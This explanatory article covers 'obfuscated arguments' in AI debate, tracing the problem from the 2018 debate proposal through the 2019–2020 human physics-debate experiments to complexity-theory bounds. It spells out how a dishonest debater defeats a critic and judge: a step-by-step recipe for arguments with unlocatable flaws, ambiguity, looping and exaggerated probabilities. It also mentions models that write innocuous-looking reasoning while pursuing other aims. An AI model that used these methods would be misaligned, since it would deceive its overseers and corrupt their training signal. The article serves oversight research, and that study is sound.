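# Obfuscated arguments: flaws that a critic knows exist but cannot find

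## What is an obfuscated argument?

An obfuscated argument is a long argument for a wrong conclusion that contains a real flaw, but finding the flaw would take more computation than anyone involved has, including whoever wrote the argument. Both sides of a dispute may know that the conclusion is wrong, and therefore that some step is wrong, without being able to identify the step. Researchers named the problem in 2020 while testing debate, a method of training AI systems, and most of the work on it since then concerns debate. However, it can arise wherever one party writes long arguments and another has to check them.

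### Generators, critics and judges

Training an AI system requires some signal of how good its work is. In Go, a short program can determine the winner from the final board. No such program exists for a research report or a draft law, so a person has to judge it. An expert may need days to read one such document properly, and training requires a great many verdicts. One response is to add a second model, the critic, to look for flaws in the argument, proof or program that the first model, the generator, produces. The judge, a human or a weaker model standing in for one, gives a verdict that sets the reward for both models.

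The critic is useful because checking a flaw that someone has pointed out takes far less work than finding it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that submits a large change to a program. The critic claims that one function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The generator traces the function through and defends the value. The critic then disputes one step of the trace, a call to a software library. The generator cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the production system runs a version that behaves differently. The judge now only has to look up a version number, and doesn't need to have read the change.

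Debate turns this kind of exchange into a training method. Two models argue opposite sides of a question, and the judge's verdict decides which of them earns the reward. Irving and colleagues proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Under their rules, a debater needs to refute only one of the opponent's points and may leave the rest unanswered. This lets the debaters reduce a huge body of possible argument to one contested line.

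In a decomposition tree, the generator splits its claim into subclaims and keeps splitting those until the pieces, called leaves, are simple enough for a human to judge directly. A tree of width q (the number of subclaims per split) and depth d (the number of levels) has q^d leaves, so ten subclaims per split over four levels make 10,000. In a debate, the critic names one subclaim as false, the generator splits only that one, and after four such choices the judge rules on a single leaf. If the splits are valid, every false claim has at least one false subclaim. So when the original claim is false, a critic that can always identify a false subclaim will reach a false leaf and win.

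The critic must be able to identify the flawed subclaim, but Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that this may take far more computation than writing the subclaims did. A dishonest generator can exploit this difference by breaking an easy question into hard ones.

### A worked example

Suppose two debaters disagree about whether 91 is a prime number, and suppose that trying out divisors is expensive for both of them. (It is not, of course. The small number is there so that a reader can follow every step.)

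The honest debater uses a test that goes back to Pierre de Fermat. If an odd number n is prime, then 2 raised to the power n − 1 leaves remainder 1 on division by n. Any other remainder proves that n is composite. For 91, start from 2¹² = 4,096 = 45 × 91 + 1, which leaves remainder 1. Since 90 = 7 × 12 + 6, the number 2⁹⁰ leaves the same remainder as 2⁶, which is 64. That is not 1, so 91 is composite. The calculation proves that 91 has a divisor without producing one. (With a number this small, a specialist can extract a factor from the remainder 64 by a further trick. Nobody knows a trick of that kind that works on the very large numbers cryptographers use.)

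The dishonest debater replies with an argument in two lines. A composite number below 100 must have a divisor between 2 and 9, because two factors of 10 or more would multiply to at least 100. So:

1. No number from 2 to 5 divides 91.
2. No number from 6 to 9 divides 91.

Suppose a dishonest debater argues that no number from 2 to 5 divides 91 and no number from 6 to 9 divides 91, so 91 is prime. The conclusion would follow if both claims were true. The honest debater knows from Fermat's test that one of them is false, but the test doesn't show which. Anyone who could reliably pick the false claim could also factor numbers. They would pick 6 to 9, split it into 6 to 7 and 8 to 9, pick again, and reach the factor 7 on the third pick.

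The dishonest debater doesn't know where the flaw is either. They wrote two lines, at least one of which had to be false, and relied on nobody being able to tell which.

For 91, finding the flaw takes at most eight divisions. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) makes the same argument about RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two secret primes. The honest debater uses a test that a computer runs almost instantly to show that the number is composite. The dishonest debater picks a number X such that a factor seems equally likely on either side of it, and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above. The honest debater can only answer that at least one of these claims must be wrong. The dishonest debater can likewise answer that some step in the proof that the test works must be wrong, though they cannot say which.

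Factoring RSA-2048 is far beyond current practice. In September 2026 Eric Lu of Cognition factored RSA-260, which has only 862 bits. This took about 4,900 days of graphics-processor time, worth some $414,000, according to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*. Freedom Bunker's *Germany Investigates Whether RSA-2048 Has Been Cracked* (2026) reports that the Anthropic engineer Steve Weis factored the slightly larger RSA-896 in the same month. John D. Cook's *New RSA number factored* estimates that factoring an 862-bit number takes roughly 2⁷⁴ operations. For a 2,048-bit number, Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* gives 2¹¹². These are rough figures from different sources, but they differ by a factor of about 275 billion.

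Barnes and Christiano offered the RSA case only as an illustration, and did not believe it would defeat a real debate, because the two arguments look too different. The honest debater could persuade a judge that errors in a proof about a primality test are much easier to find than factors of a 617-digit number. The judge would then treat a failure to find an error as evidence for the proof, but give no weight to a failure to find a factor. The judge could also learn to reject arguments shaped like the dishonest one. Barnes and Christiano were concerned about cases where no such difference exists, and believed they had seen some in debates between people about physics problems.

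### Why the judge cannot tell the difference

Barnes and Christiano also give a recipe in formal logic that needs no number theory. Let F be a false claim that the generator wants to defend. It picks some statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and asserts:

1. A.
2. If A, then F.

Because F is false, one of these lines must be false. It is line 1 if A is false and line 2 if A is true. To defend either line, which we can call P, the generator picks another statement B that is equally likely to be true or false, and asserts "if B, then P" and "if (if B, then P), then P". If P is true, both new lines are true, but if P is false, exactly one of them is false, and B determines which. Two rounds give four leaves and ten rounds give 1,024, but only one leaf is false in each case. The method needs statements that neither debater can settle, because a critic that knows whether A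 is true also knows which of the first two lines is false.

A judge who checks 50 of those 1,024 leaves at random has about one chance in twenty of finding the false one. Otherwise, all 50 are correct, as they would be in a sound argument of the same size. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) similarly describes the critic as an opponent who can do no better than guess at random.

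The critic can still tell the judge that there is a flaw somewhere, but a dishonest critic can say the same about a correct argument. Honest arguments are often long too, and often conjunctive, meaning that they fail if any one step fails. If the judge rewards complaints that don't locate a flaw, a dishonest critic can defeat any long, correct argument, but if the judge ignores them, every obfuscated argument succeeds. The honest debater can avoid this only by convincing the judge that a flaw in this sort of argument would be easy to find if it existed, which may be untrue, or true for reasons that the debater cannot put into words.

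### Three kinds of missed flaw

When a critic fails to find a flaw that is there, the cause may be any of the following.

(a) The critic lacks skill, and another model with the same amount of compute would have found the flaw. For example, a code reviewer that has never learned to compare library versions will pass the faulty change described above. Better training would fix this.

(b) The critic lacks budget. It could find the flaw with more time or more attempts, as in the dispute over 91. A reply under the 2024 post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes another very common case, in which a generator has to find the best item of some sort and offers the best it has found so far, but might have found a better one by working longer. The reply suggests giving one side more resources, then the other, and seeing whether the verdict flips.

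(c) No critic of comparable power could find the flaw, and ten or a thousand times the budget would make no practical difference. RSA-2048 is the standard case. According to the same reply, it stands out because of the "extremely wide gap" between having nothing and having a prime factor. Work on the problem does not produce a gradually improving answer that a judge could reward.

Only kind (c) yields obfuscated arguments in the strict sense. The word "comparable" matters there because a far stronger machine than either debater might find the flaw easily. UA.News' *Researchers estimate RSA-2048 could be cracked in 3 days* reports an estimate, not yet peer-reviewed, that a quantum computer with 22,593 qubits of a particular design could factor RSA-2048 in 3.14 days. Nobody has built such a computer, and the possibility of one doesn't help two debaters running on ordinary hardware find the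 flaw.

The three kinds look the same from the outside because in each the critic reports either no flaw or a flaw it cannot locate. To find out which kind it is, an experimenter has to train the critic further or raise its budget and try again. If the critic still fails, it may only need even more training or a larger budget.

### What "cannot find" means

Finding the flaw in an obfuscated argument is computationally infeasible, meaning that it is possible with unlimited computing but takes far more than anyone could realistically use. The flaw can be found in principle, though people sometimes say otherwise, because a finite argument has finitely many steps and someone who checks all of them will reach the bad one. Similarly, dividing RSA-2048 by every number up to its square root would find a factor, after something like 10³⁰⁸ divisions. According to *An alignment safety case sketch based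 on debate* (2025), the danger to training is that opening up the whole debate would expose the argument as false, but debaters with limited computing may never reach that result. Barnes and Christiano add that anyone able to check every step has no need of a clever debate, because both sides could write out their proofs in full and have a model check them.

How firmly one can assert the infeasibility depends on where the claim comes from.

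Li and colleagues prove a bound for a setting where the judge is a black box, meaning that the debaters can ask the judge questions but cannot inspect how the judge arrives at the answers. For a conjunctive argument whose leaves are all different questions, the bound implies that a checker who wants the right verdict at least nine times in ten must ask the judge about at least 80 per cent of the leaves, which is 8,000 leaves out of 10,000. The checker needs to ask about so many because an error in any other leaf changes nothing the checker sees. Extra intelligence or computing does not help, since the bound is on the number of questions to the judge. The proof assumes that asking the judge is the only way to learn whether a leaf is true, but a critic that knows the subject may often have other ways.

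The claim is conditional in the RSA case because no one has proved that factoring is hard. Cryptographers assume it is because no one has found a fast method for ordinary computers, and a discovery could overturn that assumption. In November 2026, rumours spread that an AI company had broken RSA-2048. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reported on 1 December that the rumours were false. The results that Anthropic did publish concerned a different family of encryption schemes. If the rumours had been true, the standard example of kind (c) would have become an example of kind (b).

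In other cases, the only evidence is that a critic looked for a flaw and did not find one. This is the weakest evidence, because a critic of kind (a) or (b) would also have failed. Observations also differ between settings. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), a study of debates between people, did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem in its setting, but left open whether harder questions would produce them.

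### Two other uses of the word

Programmers use "obfuscation" to mean deliberately scrambling code so that it runs as before but is hard for people to follow. AI safety researchers also use the word when a model writes harmless-looking reasoning while pursuing something else, for example because its training penalised suspicious-looking reasoning. In both cases one side has information that the other lacks, since the programmer keeps a readable copy of the code and the model's internal computation differs from the reasoning it displays.

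The model that writes an obfuscated argument cannot locate the flaw in it. Questioning the model or examining its internal workings might reveal that it expects its conclusion to be false, but would not reveal where the flaw lies.

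## How was the problem discovered?

The researchers who proposed debate knew that their theory gave the debaters far more computing power than a real model has. This weakness showed up in practice two years later, when a team at OpenAI had people debate physics questions. The team changed the rules to stop each dishonest trick it found, until it found one that no rule change seemed to stop.

### The hope of 2018

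*AI safety via debate*, by Irving, Christiano and Amodei, rests on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In its example about where to go on holiday, Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge can decide without hearing about beaches or the weather, because if Alice had a stronger objection than the passport, she would have raised it. So the single path that two strong opponents take through the tree of possible points and replies is evidence about the whole tree.

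Their more exact example is counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are 170 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. She must also say how many of them lie below 500. The true figures are 95 below 500 and 73 above, so however she divides her 170, at least one half is wrong. Bob names a wrong half, Alice divides the count for that half in the same way, and after at most ten rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check whether that number is prime.

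This takes very little work from the judge. A claim about the primes below 10¹⁰⁰ would take 333 rounds. But Bob has to know in every round which half is wrong, and the fastest counting method the paper cites would need about 10⁵⁰ steps for numbers of that size. Irving and his co-authors dealt with this by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power. They did not expect real models to meet this assumption, and they listed it among those a better theory should revisit.

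Another of their examples depends on the same assumption. Two debaters argue over a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. Alice says the proof first goes wrong at one lemma, more than 1,700 pages in. Bob defends the lemma, and the two narrow their dispute to one logical step that the judge can check. Irving and his co-authors worried about whether a judge could follow this debate, but they assumed that Alice could find the error.

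The one experiment in "AI safety via debate" could not have exposed the problem. Two programs were given a picture of a handwritten digit and took turns revealing pixels to a judge, a small neural network. The honest program argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. Given six random pixels, the judge identified the digit correctly 59.4 per cent of the time. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the judge ruled for the honest program on 88.9 per cent of the pictures. Both programs had access to the whole picture, and the game was small enough for them to search ahead for good moves, so the honest one never had to attack a claim whose flaw it could not find.

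### Questions that outlast the judge's patience

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, studied mathematically when debate leads to the truth. In their simplest model, the world is a long list of facts that both debaters know. Each debater may reveal N facts, always truthfully, and the judge draws the correct statistical conclusion from each. If the answer depends on N facts or fewer, the honest debater can reveal them all and win. If it depends on N + 1, the judge can end up as wrong as possible.

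They describe three sorts of question that go badly:

- Some questions are unfair to one side. If the question is whether all of K switches are on, and they are, the honest debater has to show every one of them. The opponent only has to talk about something else.
- Some debates are unstable. If the question is whether an odd number of switches is on, the judge learns nothing until the last switch is visible. A judge who expects most switches to be off does worse, and swings confidently from one answer to the other with each new switch.
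- Some questions let the dishonest debater stall. Suppose that the right answer would fail if some unlikely problem occurred, unless an equally unlikely fix had also occurred, and that both did. The dishonest debater reveals the problem and the judge's estimate drops to zero. The honest debater then has to spend a turn revealing the fix. With enough problems of this kind, or with fixes that take several turns to explain, the debate ends before the honest debater has made a case.

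The first and third of these anticipate the obfuscated argument, since they show how a long argument whose claims must all be true puts the honest side at a disadvantage. But Kovařík and Carey's honest debater knows exactly what to show and runs out of turns, whereas an honest debater facing an obfuscated argument could have unlimited turns and still not know what to show. Kovařík and Carey also proposed that if the result changes a good deal when the debaters swap speaking order, the debate is probably not tracking the truth. That check would probably miss an obfuscated argument, because speaking last doesn't help a debater who can't find the flaw.

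### People in place of models

*Writeup* describes debate experiments that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI ran in the second half of 2019. They used people because no model of that time could hold a serious debate in ordinary language. Debaters who understood a physics problem well stood in for highly capable models, and a judge who knew little physics stood in for the human supervisor. One debater honestly defended the correct answer, while the other defended a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to identify the correct answer more than 90 per cent of the time, after at most ten minutes of reading.

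The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little mathematics. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the question is whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when the ice melts. (It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water, with or without a bubble.) The team wanted questions that debaters could answer by understanding the physics, so it dropped one about slinkies. Videos clearly showed what a slinky does, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could find a convincing explanation.

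At first the team planned to collect statistics. Debaters would exchange free-text messages of up to 350 characters, and workers from the online marketplace Mechanical Turk would judge the transcripts. The team would compare the workers' accuracy with that of their guesses before reading anything and after reading one explanation of either the right or the wrong answer. But the workers hurried, and the results were still unreliable when the team brought in clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on each debate. Barnes and colleagues concluded that they needed honesty to have an advantage so clear that everyone taking part could feel it, rather than a small gain over a baseline. They could look for such an advantage much faster than they could run statistical comparisons, so they tried out rules among themselves, looked for ways to cheat, and changed the rules.

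By the time of the 2020 experiments, Barnes and Christiano were also screening outside judges. They accepted only people who answered all five questions of a critical reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. This gave them attentive judges who would still find the debated problems hard.

### Four tricks and their repairs

In the free-text debates, the dishonest debater relied mainly on evasion. In one debate, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand and asked another question in return. The judge, who didn't know the physics, could not tell whether this was a fair request for clarification.

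To put the idea of walking down one path of a tree into practice, the team replaced free text with structured rounds. Each debater supports a position with two to four short claims and may object to the other's claims. The debater who made the claim accepts or contests the objection, and the next round covers only one contested objection. When neither debater contests an objection, or the debate reaches its maximum depth, the judge decides the last round, and the winner of that round wins the whole debate.

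Structured rounds made ambiguity more useful to dishonest debaters. Barnes gave an example in a 2021 interview on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP. In a question about icebergs with different things inside them, the dishonest debater used "the iceberg" sometimes for the ice alone and sometimes for the ice together with the air bubble inside it. Suppose such a debater claims X, and also that X implies the answer. If the opponent attacks X, the debater interprets X in a weak sense that is easy to defend. If the opponent attacks the implication, the debater interprets X in a stronger sense. The judge of the final round sees only one of these interpretations, so doesn't notice that the meaning changed.

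The repair was cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent, saved when the opponent made the statement. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument the debate went on to attack, so it cannot pick the convenient meaning. If it answers at random, the questioner can ask several times and show the judge a contradiction. If it settles on one meaning, the honest debater attacks the part of the argument that needs the other meaning. Barnes had first thought of making debaters write down all their claims in advance, but gave this up because nobody could list everything they might need to say. The idea of using an earlier copy came out of a conversation with Chelsea Voss. In theory, cross-examination also enlarged the class of questions that debaters with unlimited computing power could settle.

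Because people, unlike programs, are hard to copy, the team tried having a teammate answer the questions after reading the debate only up to the statement at issue. They also tried letting a debater who got an unexpected answer go back and change earlier moves.

The third trick was looping. If a rule picked one side at random to decide where the debate went next, the dishonest debater could keep steering back to the same question, so the debate would never reach a claim that the judge could settle. A forced draw is nearly as bad as a false win, since a method that mostly produces draws gives no training signal. So the team made debaters give up a small part of their score for the right to choose. An honest debater who has spotted a mistake loses points for a few rounds, reaches the mistake and regains those points by winning, while a dishonest debater who attacks a sound argument keeps losing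 points and finds no mistake.

The fourth trick was to exaggerate probabilities. Suppose a claim has a 98 per cent chance of being true. The honest debater says 98 per cent, and the dishonest debater says 99.99 per cent. If the answer that looks more accurate wins, the dishonest debater wins 98 times in 100. Barnes and Christiano instead scored the debaters on a logarithmic scale. Compared with the honest debater, the dishonest one then gains about 0.02 points when the claim is true and loses about 5.3 points when it is false, an average loss of about 0.09 points per claim.

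Another rule made each answer conditional on the earlier ones. Suppose a dishonest debater claims both A and B, and the honest debater knows only that they cannot both be true. The honest debater can then give A a 50 per cent chance, and give B no chance if A is true. This lets the honest debater state precisely that one of the claims is wrong without knowing which, but it does not help the judge find out which.

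### The trick that remained

Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that perfect play might be impossible for any real debater. By the end of the 2019 work, Barnes and colleagues had identified their next problem as arguments too big for either debater to understand. Under their rules, an argument stood if the opponent could not point to a flaw in it. In December 2020 Barnes and Christiano reported a new finding, that a dishonest debater could often produce such arguments on purpose, in ordinary language, about ordinary physics.

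Their recipe runs as follows:

1. Take the answer you have to defend, whether or not it is true.
2. Find a related subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right, and has about a 50 per cent chance of being true if your answer is wrong.
3. Check that the subclaim has enough content to support your answer if people accept it.
4. Check that it sounds like something an honest debater would say.
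5. Argue that the subclaim is true and that your answer follows from it, and then repeat the procedure.

Suppose that the answer is wrong and that the debater has collected ten subclaims, each with an independent 50 per cent chance of being true. All ten are true with probability 2⁻¹⁰, or one in 1,024. So the chance that at least one is false is 1 − 2⁻¹⁰, which is about 99.9 per cent, and on average five are false. From a few substantial falsehoods, one can derive almost anything. (Ten claims about one iceberg are unlikely to be fully independent, so the exact figure is only an illustration.)

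When five of the ten subclaims are false, an opponent who attacks one at random has an even chance of picking a false one. But the dishonest debater then defends that subclaim with new subclaims made by the same recipe, and the opponent has to guess again. In the formal-logic version of the recipe, only one of the 1,024 leaves is false, so a guessing opponent almost never reaches it.

The rule about paying to choose makes this worse for the honest debater. Barnes told Filan that the payments work because the debaters know which mistake is real. An honest debater who doesn't know pays to guess and almost always ends up at a true claim.

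### Honest and dishonest trees

Barnes and Christiano published example trees for three problems, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Each node is a subquestion with two answers, one from the honest debater and one from the dishonest debater. In one tree the false answer is "It speeds up", and the dishonest debater answers "yes" to the first two subquestions, which together should imply it. Such an argument fails if some node doesn't follow from the nodes below it, or if some dishonest answer is obviously worse than the honest one. Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find the failure short of reading every node. At all the early splits, it was unclear which half contained the mistake.

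They then drew partial trees for honest arguments to see whether these trees looked different. The trees had around 30 nodes with less than half of the argument expanded. For an honest argument about three icebergs, they wrote more than 20 nodes and reached a leaf in only one branch. Honest trees can also contain weak places. One node in the iceberg tree was so badly prepared that the honest debater would probably have lost if the judge had ruled on it, and would have had to rebuild that part around all the forces acting on the iceberg.

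The largest disagreement at the leaves was over a claim whose probability the honest debater put at nearly 100 per cent and the dishonest debater put at 96 per cent. If an argument needs all of 30 claims to hold and each has an independent 96 per cent chance, the chance that the whole argument holds is 0.96³⁰, or about 29 per cent. The dishonest debater can therefore concede that each claim is very probably true and still deny the conclusion.

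To reject that denial, the judge has to tell "practically certain" from "96 per cent" on a single physics claim. If the honest debater says 99.9 per cent and answers are scored on a logarithmic scale, the honest answer scores better on average than 96 per cent only if the claim's true probability is above about 98.9 per cent. Barnes and Christiano found that judges often needed to be at least 99 per cent confident to favour the honest side. They thought this was probably too much to ask of their judges, whom they had chosen for not knowing much physics.

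In an obfuscated argument, the roles are reversed. The honest debater concedes that each leaf is very probably true but still denies the conclusion, and the two situations look alike to the judge.

The length of an argument tree doesn't show whether it is dishonest, since honest trees are often just as long. A dishonest argument also isn't the reason anyone believes its conclusion, but the same can be true of an honest one. An honest expert may have reached the answer by intuition or a shortcut, and then has to build a longer argument for a judge who does not share the intuition.

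The trick also worked in free-text debates, but it was less clear how much it mattered there, because a dishonest debater who can write anything has many other ways to confuse a judge.

### What nobody measured

As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had studied. This was their judgement after more than a year of work on these debates, supported by a handful of published trees that readers can examine. They did not report how many debates they ran, how often obfuscated arguments beat honest ones, or how often judges mistook one for the other.

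In the interview with Filan, Barnes said that the team had written a number of these arguments, "eyeballed" them and found them convincing enough to move on to other work. She called the result "really not very solid" and did not think it should necessarily persuade others. She might notice that an argument in mechanics looked suspicious, since arguments from energy are usually simpler than arguments from forces, but she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looked like in quantum physics, which she knew less well.

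One reader of the 2020 post asked whether anyone had shown the transcripts to other experts to see whether they could find the flaws, and the reply was that nobody had done so systematically. The same reader wondered whether the effect was peculiar to physics, and suggested that the honest debater could start a second debate about whether the opponent's argument was obfuscated. According to the reply, a second debate was the obvious next step, but the honest debater's reasons might come down to having solved many such problems and feeling that the opponent's approach was messy, which is hard to prove to a layperson in a debate.

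Another reader proposed that both debaters write out their arguments beforehand and quote from each other's text. According to the reply, this would work and is close to how one would run debates in practice, but it covers only arguments short enough to write down, and the hope in 2018 had been to reach far larger ones. A third reader doubted that most bad arguments are obfuscated, because people who disagree about religion or politics usually start from different premises, and each side's beliefs are nearly consistent. That seems right about people, but it matters less for training, where two copies of the same model argue and can be expected to start from the same beliefs.

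The problem also arises in iterated amplification, a related training method in which a person splits a question into subquestions, a model answers them, and a new model learns to imitate the combined result. The equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a split containing questions that the model cannot answer, and a person cannot always tell a good split from a bad one without unpacking the whole tree of subquestions. Barnes told Filan that she, and she thought Christiano, mostly expected future systems to use something closer to amplification. They had studied debate because it was easier to try out with people. A debate needs two debaters and a judge, whereas a tree with 30 nodes would need 30 participants who each saw only their own part.

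Barnes and Christiano gave up their original hope and came to think that debate could reliably check only arguments in which a random search would find a flaw if there was one. Many important decisions, they thought, do not rest on such arguments, because people can know something without being able to explain it fully. A physicist may be justified in being 90 per cent confident in an answer without being able to write out, in reasonable time, a justification whose every step a layperson can check. Much of the knowledge of experts and trained models comes from having seen many cases. Barnes and Christiano turned to methods for checking such knowledge directly. In one of these, imitative generalisation, people judge whether the general rules that a model has drawn from its data are plausible, and then use those rules to make predictions themselves.

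Barnes still wanted someone to run the missing experiment, to confirm that obfuscated arguments exist and that people cannot tell them from honest ones. But she warned Filan that a negative result with human debaters might not be very reassuring, because people don't normally think this way and may be poor at inventing such arguments, while debaters trained to win could become very good at it.

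## How hard can it be to find a flaw that is known to exist?

Barnes and Christiano ended up trusting only arguments whose flaws a random search would find. A random search is more likely to succeed when an argument has more flaws. Suppose an argument has 10,000 steps and a critic has time to check 100 of them, picked at random. If one step is wrong, the critic finds it 1 per cent of the time, and would have to check 9,000 steps to have a 90 per cent chance of finding it. If 69 steps are wrong, the critic finds at least one of them about half the time with 100 checks. If 500 are wrong, it finds at least one 99.4 per cent of the time, because each check misses with probability 0.95 and 0.95¹⁰⁰ is about 0.006.

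Splitting the argument into a tree does not improve these odds for a critic that has to guess. In a tree of width q and depth d with one false leaf, a critic that picks a random subclaim at every split reaches that leaf with probability 1/q^d, which is 1 in 10,000 for ten subclaims per split over four levels. In 10,000 repeated debates, the critic would have about a 63 per cent chance of reaching the false leaf at least once. Checking every leaf once would also take 10,000 verdicts, but would be certain to find the false one.

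The tree does help a critic that can pick the false subclaim more often than chance. A critic that picks it half the time, rather than one time in ten, reaches the false leaf in one debate out of 16. One that is right nine times in ten gets there in about two debates out of three. But the chance of making a mistake along the way grows with depth. If an argument with about a million leaves splits in two at each of 20 levels, a critic that is right nine times in ten reaches the false leaf in 12 per cent of debates.

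Much depends on whether a critic that knows a flaw exists can find it more reliably than by guessing, and on how much computation this takes. Computer scientists have answered some precise versions of this question in complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them.

### Five classes of problem

Complexity theorists call an amount of work polynomial if it grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, such as n² or n³. They call it exponential if it grows like 2ⁿ, which doubles with each extra symbol. Five classes of yes-or-no question matter for debate:

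- P contains the questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time.
- NP contains the questions whose "yes" answers have a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, as a divisor certifies that a number is composite.
- MA, short for Merlin–Arthur, is like NP except that the checker may toss coins and accept a small chance of error.
- PSPACE contains the questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
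- NEXP is like NP except that the certificate may be exponentially long, and so may the check.

Each class contains the ones listed before it. Most theorists expect NP and MA to be equal and PSPACE to be far larger, but nobody has proved even that PSPACE is larger than P.

### What unlimited computing makes possible

*AI safety via debate* replaces the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm and works out which questions it can settle with help. On its own, the algorithm can answer the questions in P. If a single debater gives it evidence to check, it can answer those in NP. With two debaters, the first wins by finding a statement for which the judge rules in its favour whatever the second replies. Each further pair of turns adds another condition of the form "there is a move such that, for every reply". If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, the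 judge can settle every question in PSPACE.

A long computation shows how this works. A machine with 100 bits of memory can run for up to 2¹⁰⁰ steps, about 10³⁰, before it has to repeat itself. The generator claims that the machine finishes in a certain state, and the debate goes as follows:

1. The generator writes down the state of the machine halfway through the run.
2. If the claimed final state is wrong, the machine either doesn't get from the start to the claimed midpoint or doesn't get from that midpoint to the claimed end. The critic names a half that is false.
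3. The generator writes down the midpoint of that half, the critic names a false quarter, and so on. After 100 rounds they disagree about a single step.
4. The judge checks that step.

The transcript comes to about 10,000 bits, and the judge never has to think about more than one step of the machine.

Real debaters fail at step 2, as in the prime-counting example. The critic needs to know the machine's true state at the midpoint, and in general the only known way to find it is to run the machine for 2⁹⁹ steps. An honest generator has the same problem, because it has to supply the true midpoints. The theorem avoids both problems by allowing the debaters unlimited computation.

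Whether a bounded critic can carry out step 2 depends on how it knows the final state is wrong. Suppose each step of the machine only rearranges the bits in its memory, so the number of ones never changes. The machine starts with 40 ones, and the generator claims it ends with 41. The critic only has to count the ones in the claimed midpoint. If there are 40, the second half is false; otherwise the first half is. The same count works at every later split. Suppose instead the critic knows the right final state from long experience with such machines, or from a calculation that applies only to the whole run. Then it can't tell from the claimed midpoint which half is false, and it has to guess 100 times in a row. An honest debater facing an obfuscated argument is in this second position.

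Cross-examination, the rule that lets a debater question an earlier copy of its opponent, raised the limit from PSPACE to NEXP, again for debaters with unlimited computing. For example, a short program could describe a map with 2¹⁰⁰ countries by reporting whether any two share a border. The generator claims that the map can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbours match. Such a colouring is too long to write out, but the critic can name two neighbouring countries, and the judge can ask separate copies of the generator for the colour of each. Since neither copy knows which pair is in dispute, they have to answer from one fixed colouring or contradict themselves. If the claim is false, every colouring gives at least one pair of neighbours the same colour. The critic still has to find that pair among 2¹⁰⁰ countries, which is the difficulty in step 2 in another form.

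### Why bounded debaters stop at MA

Barnes and Christiano concluded that, if the honest debater has limited computing power, a judge can essentially trust only what that debater could verify with its own resources. In complexity terms, polynomial-time debaters can settle only problems in MA, because they can write only polynomially long arguments, which a checker could read directly, like certificates in NP.

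Because an MA checker can use randomness, it can also check some larger arguments. A polynomial-time debater is a program of moderate size, so the program can serve as the certificate. The checker runs it on randomly chosen branches of the tree and looks at the leaves. A modest sample exposes a flawed argument, however large the tree, if the argument fails only when many leaves are false. But if one false leaf is enough to make the argument fail, the sample will almost certainly miss it in a large tree, and the checker still can't tell whether the argument is sound.

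Barnes and Christiano thought debate might still verify arguments too large for unaided people, but only if those arguments were small compared with the computation spent on training. If a training run has enough computation for a million leaf checks on a question, it can handle a fragile argument of about a million steps.

They admitted that a complaint about being confined to MA might look academic, and they stated their conclusion as a remark within an analogy, without proving it. The conclusion concerns what a judge could trust across every question of a given size, under the rules they had at the time. A critic may still find the flaw in a particular argument when the subject provides a clue, as the count of ones did.

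### Cheap for the judge, expensive for the critic

The judge's share of the work stays small throughout. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) quantifies it using a question's Debate Query Complexity, which is the smallest number of bits a judge must read, from the question and the transcript together, to rule correctly whenever the debater on the right side plays well.

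The main method uses a circuit, a calculation broken down into gates that each combine two bits into one. The generator writes down the value of every gate, and the critic names one gate whose value doesn't follow from its two inputs. The judge reads that gate's number, its claimed value and its two inputs, and checks whether the value follows from the inputs. For a circuit with s gates, the judge reads log₂ s + 3 bits, which is 23 bits for a million gates.

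Alternatively, the debaters can take turns choosing a path through the circuit from its output back to the question, with the judge reading about one bit per layer. For a million-bit question whose circuit has a million layers and a trillion gates, the judge would read about a million bits this way, compared with 43 using the first method.

The judge can't do much better than this. Each bit the judge reads can lead to one of two next places to look, so a judge who reads k bits could look in at most 2^k different places, depending on what the bits are. If the answer depends on all n bits of the question, k must be at least log₂ n. A judge who picks places at random and is allowed to be wrong one time in three still needs to read at least log₂ n − 3 bits.

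Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the questions of length n that a judge can settle by reading a number of bits proportional to log n are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE plus a short hint that depends on the question's length but not its content. They put the number at around 20 bits for a million-bit question, however hard it is. That figure should be treated as a minimum, because the theorem allows a constant multiple of log n. If the judge's procedure for deciding a debate took n³ gates, the judge would need to read 63 bits, which would still be easy for a human.

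None of this makes the critic's job easier. To settle a question in PSPACE, the debaters first hold a full debate, for instance by repeatedly halving a long computation. The generator then writes out the judge's calculation on the transcript, gate by gate, and the critic points to a wrong gate. A realistic critic could find one, because it only has to redo a calculation of moderate size. It would also need to know the judge's procedure, which it would not if the judge were a person. But before that, the critic must have picked the false half in every round.

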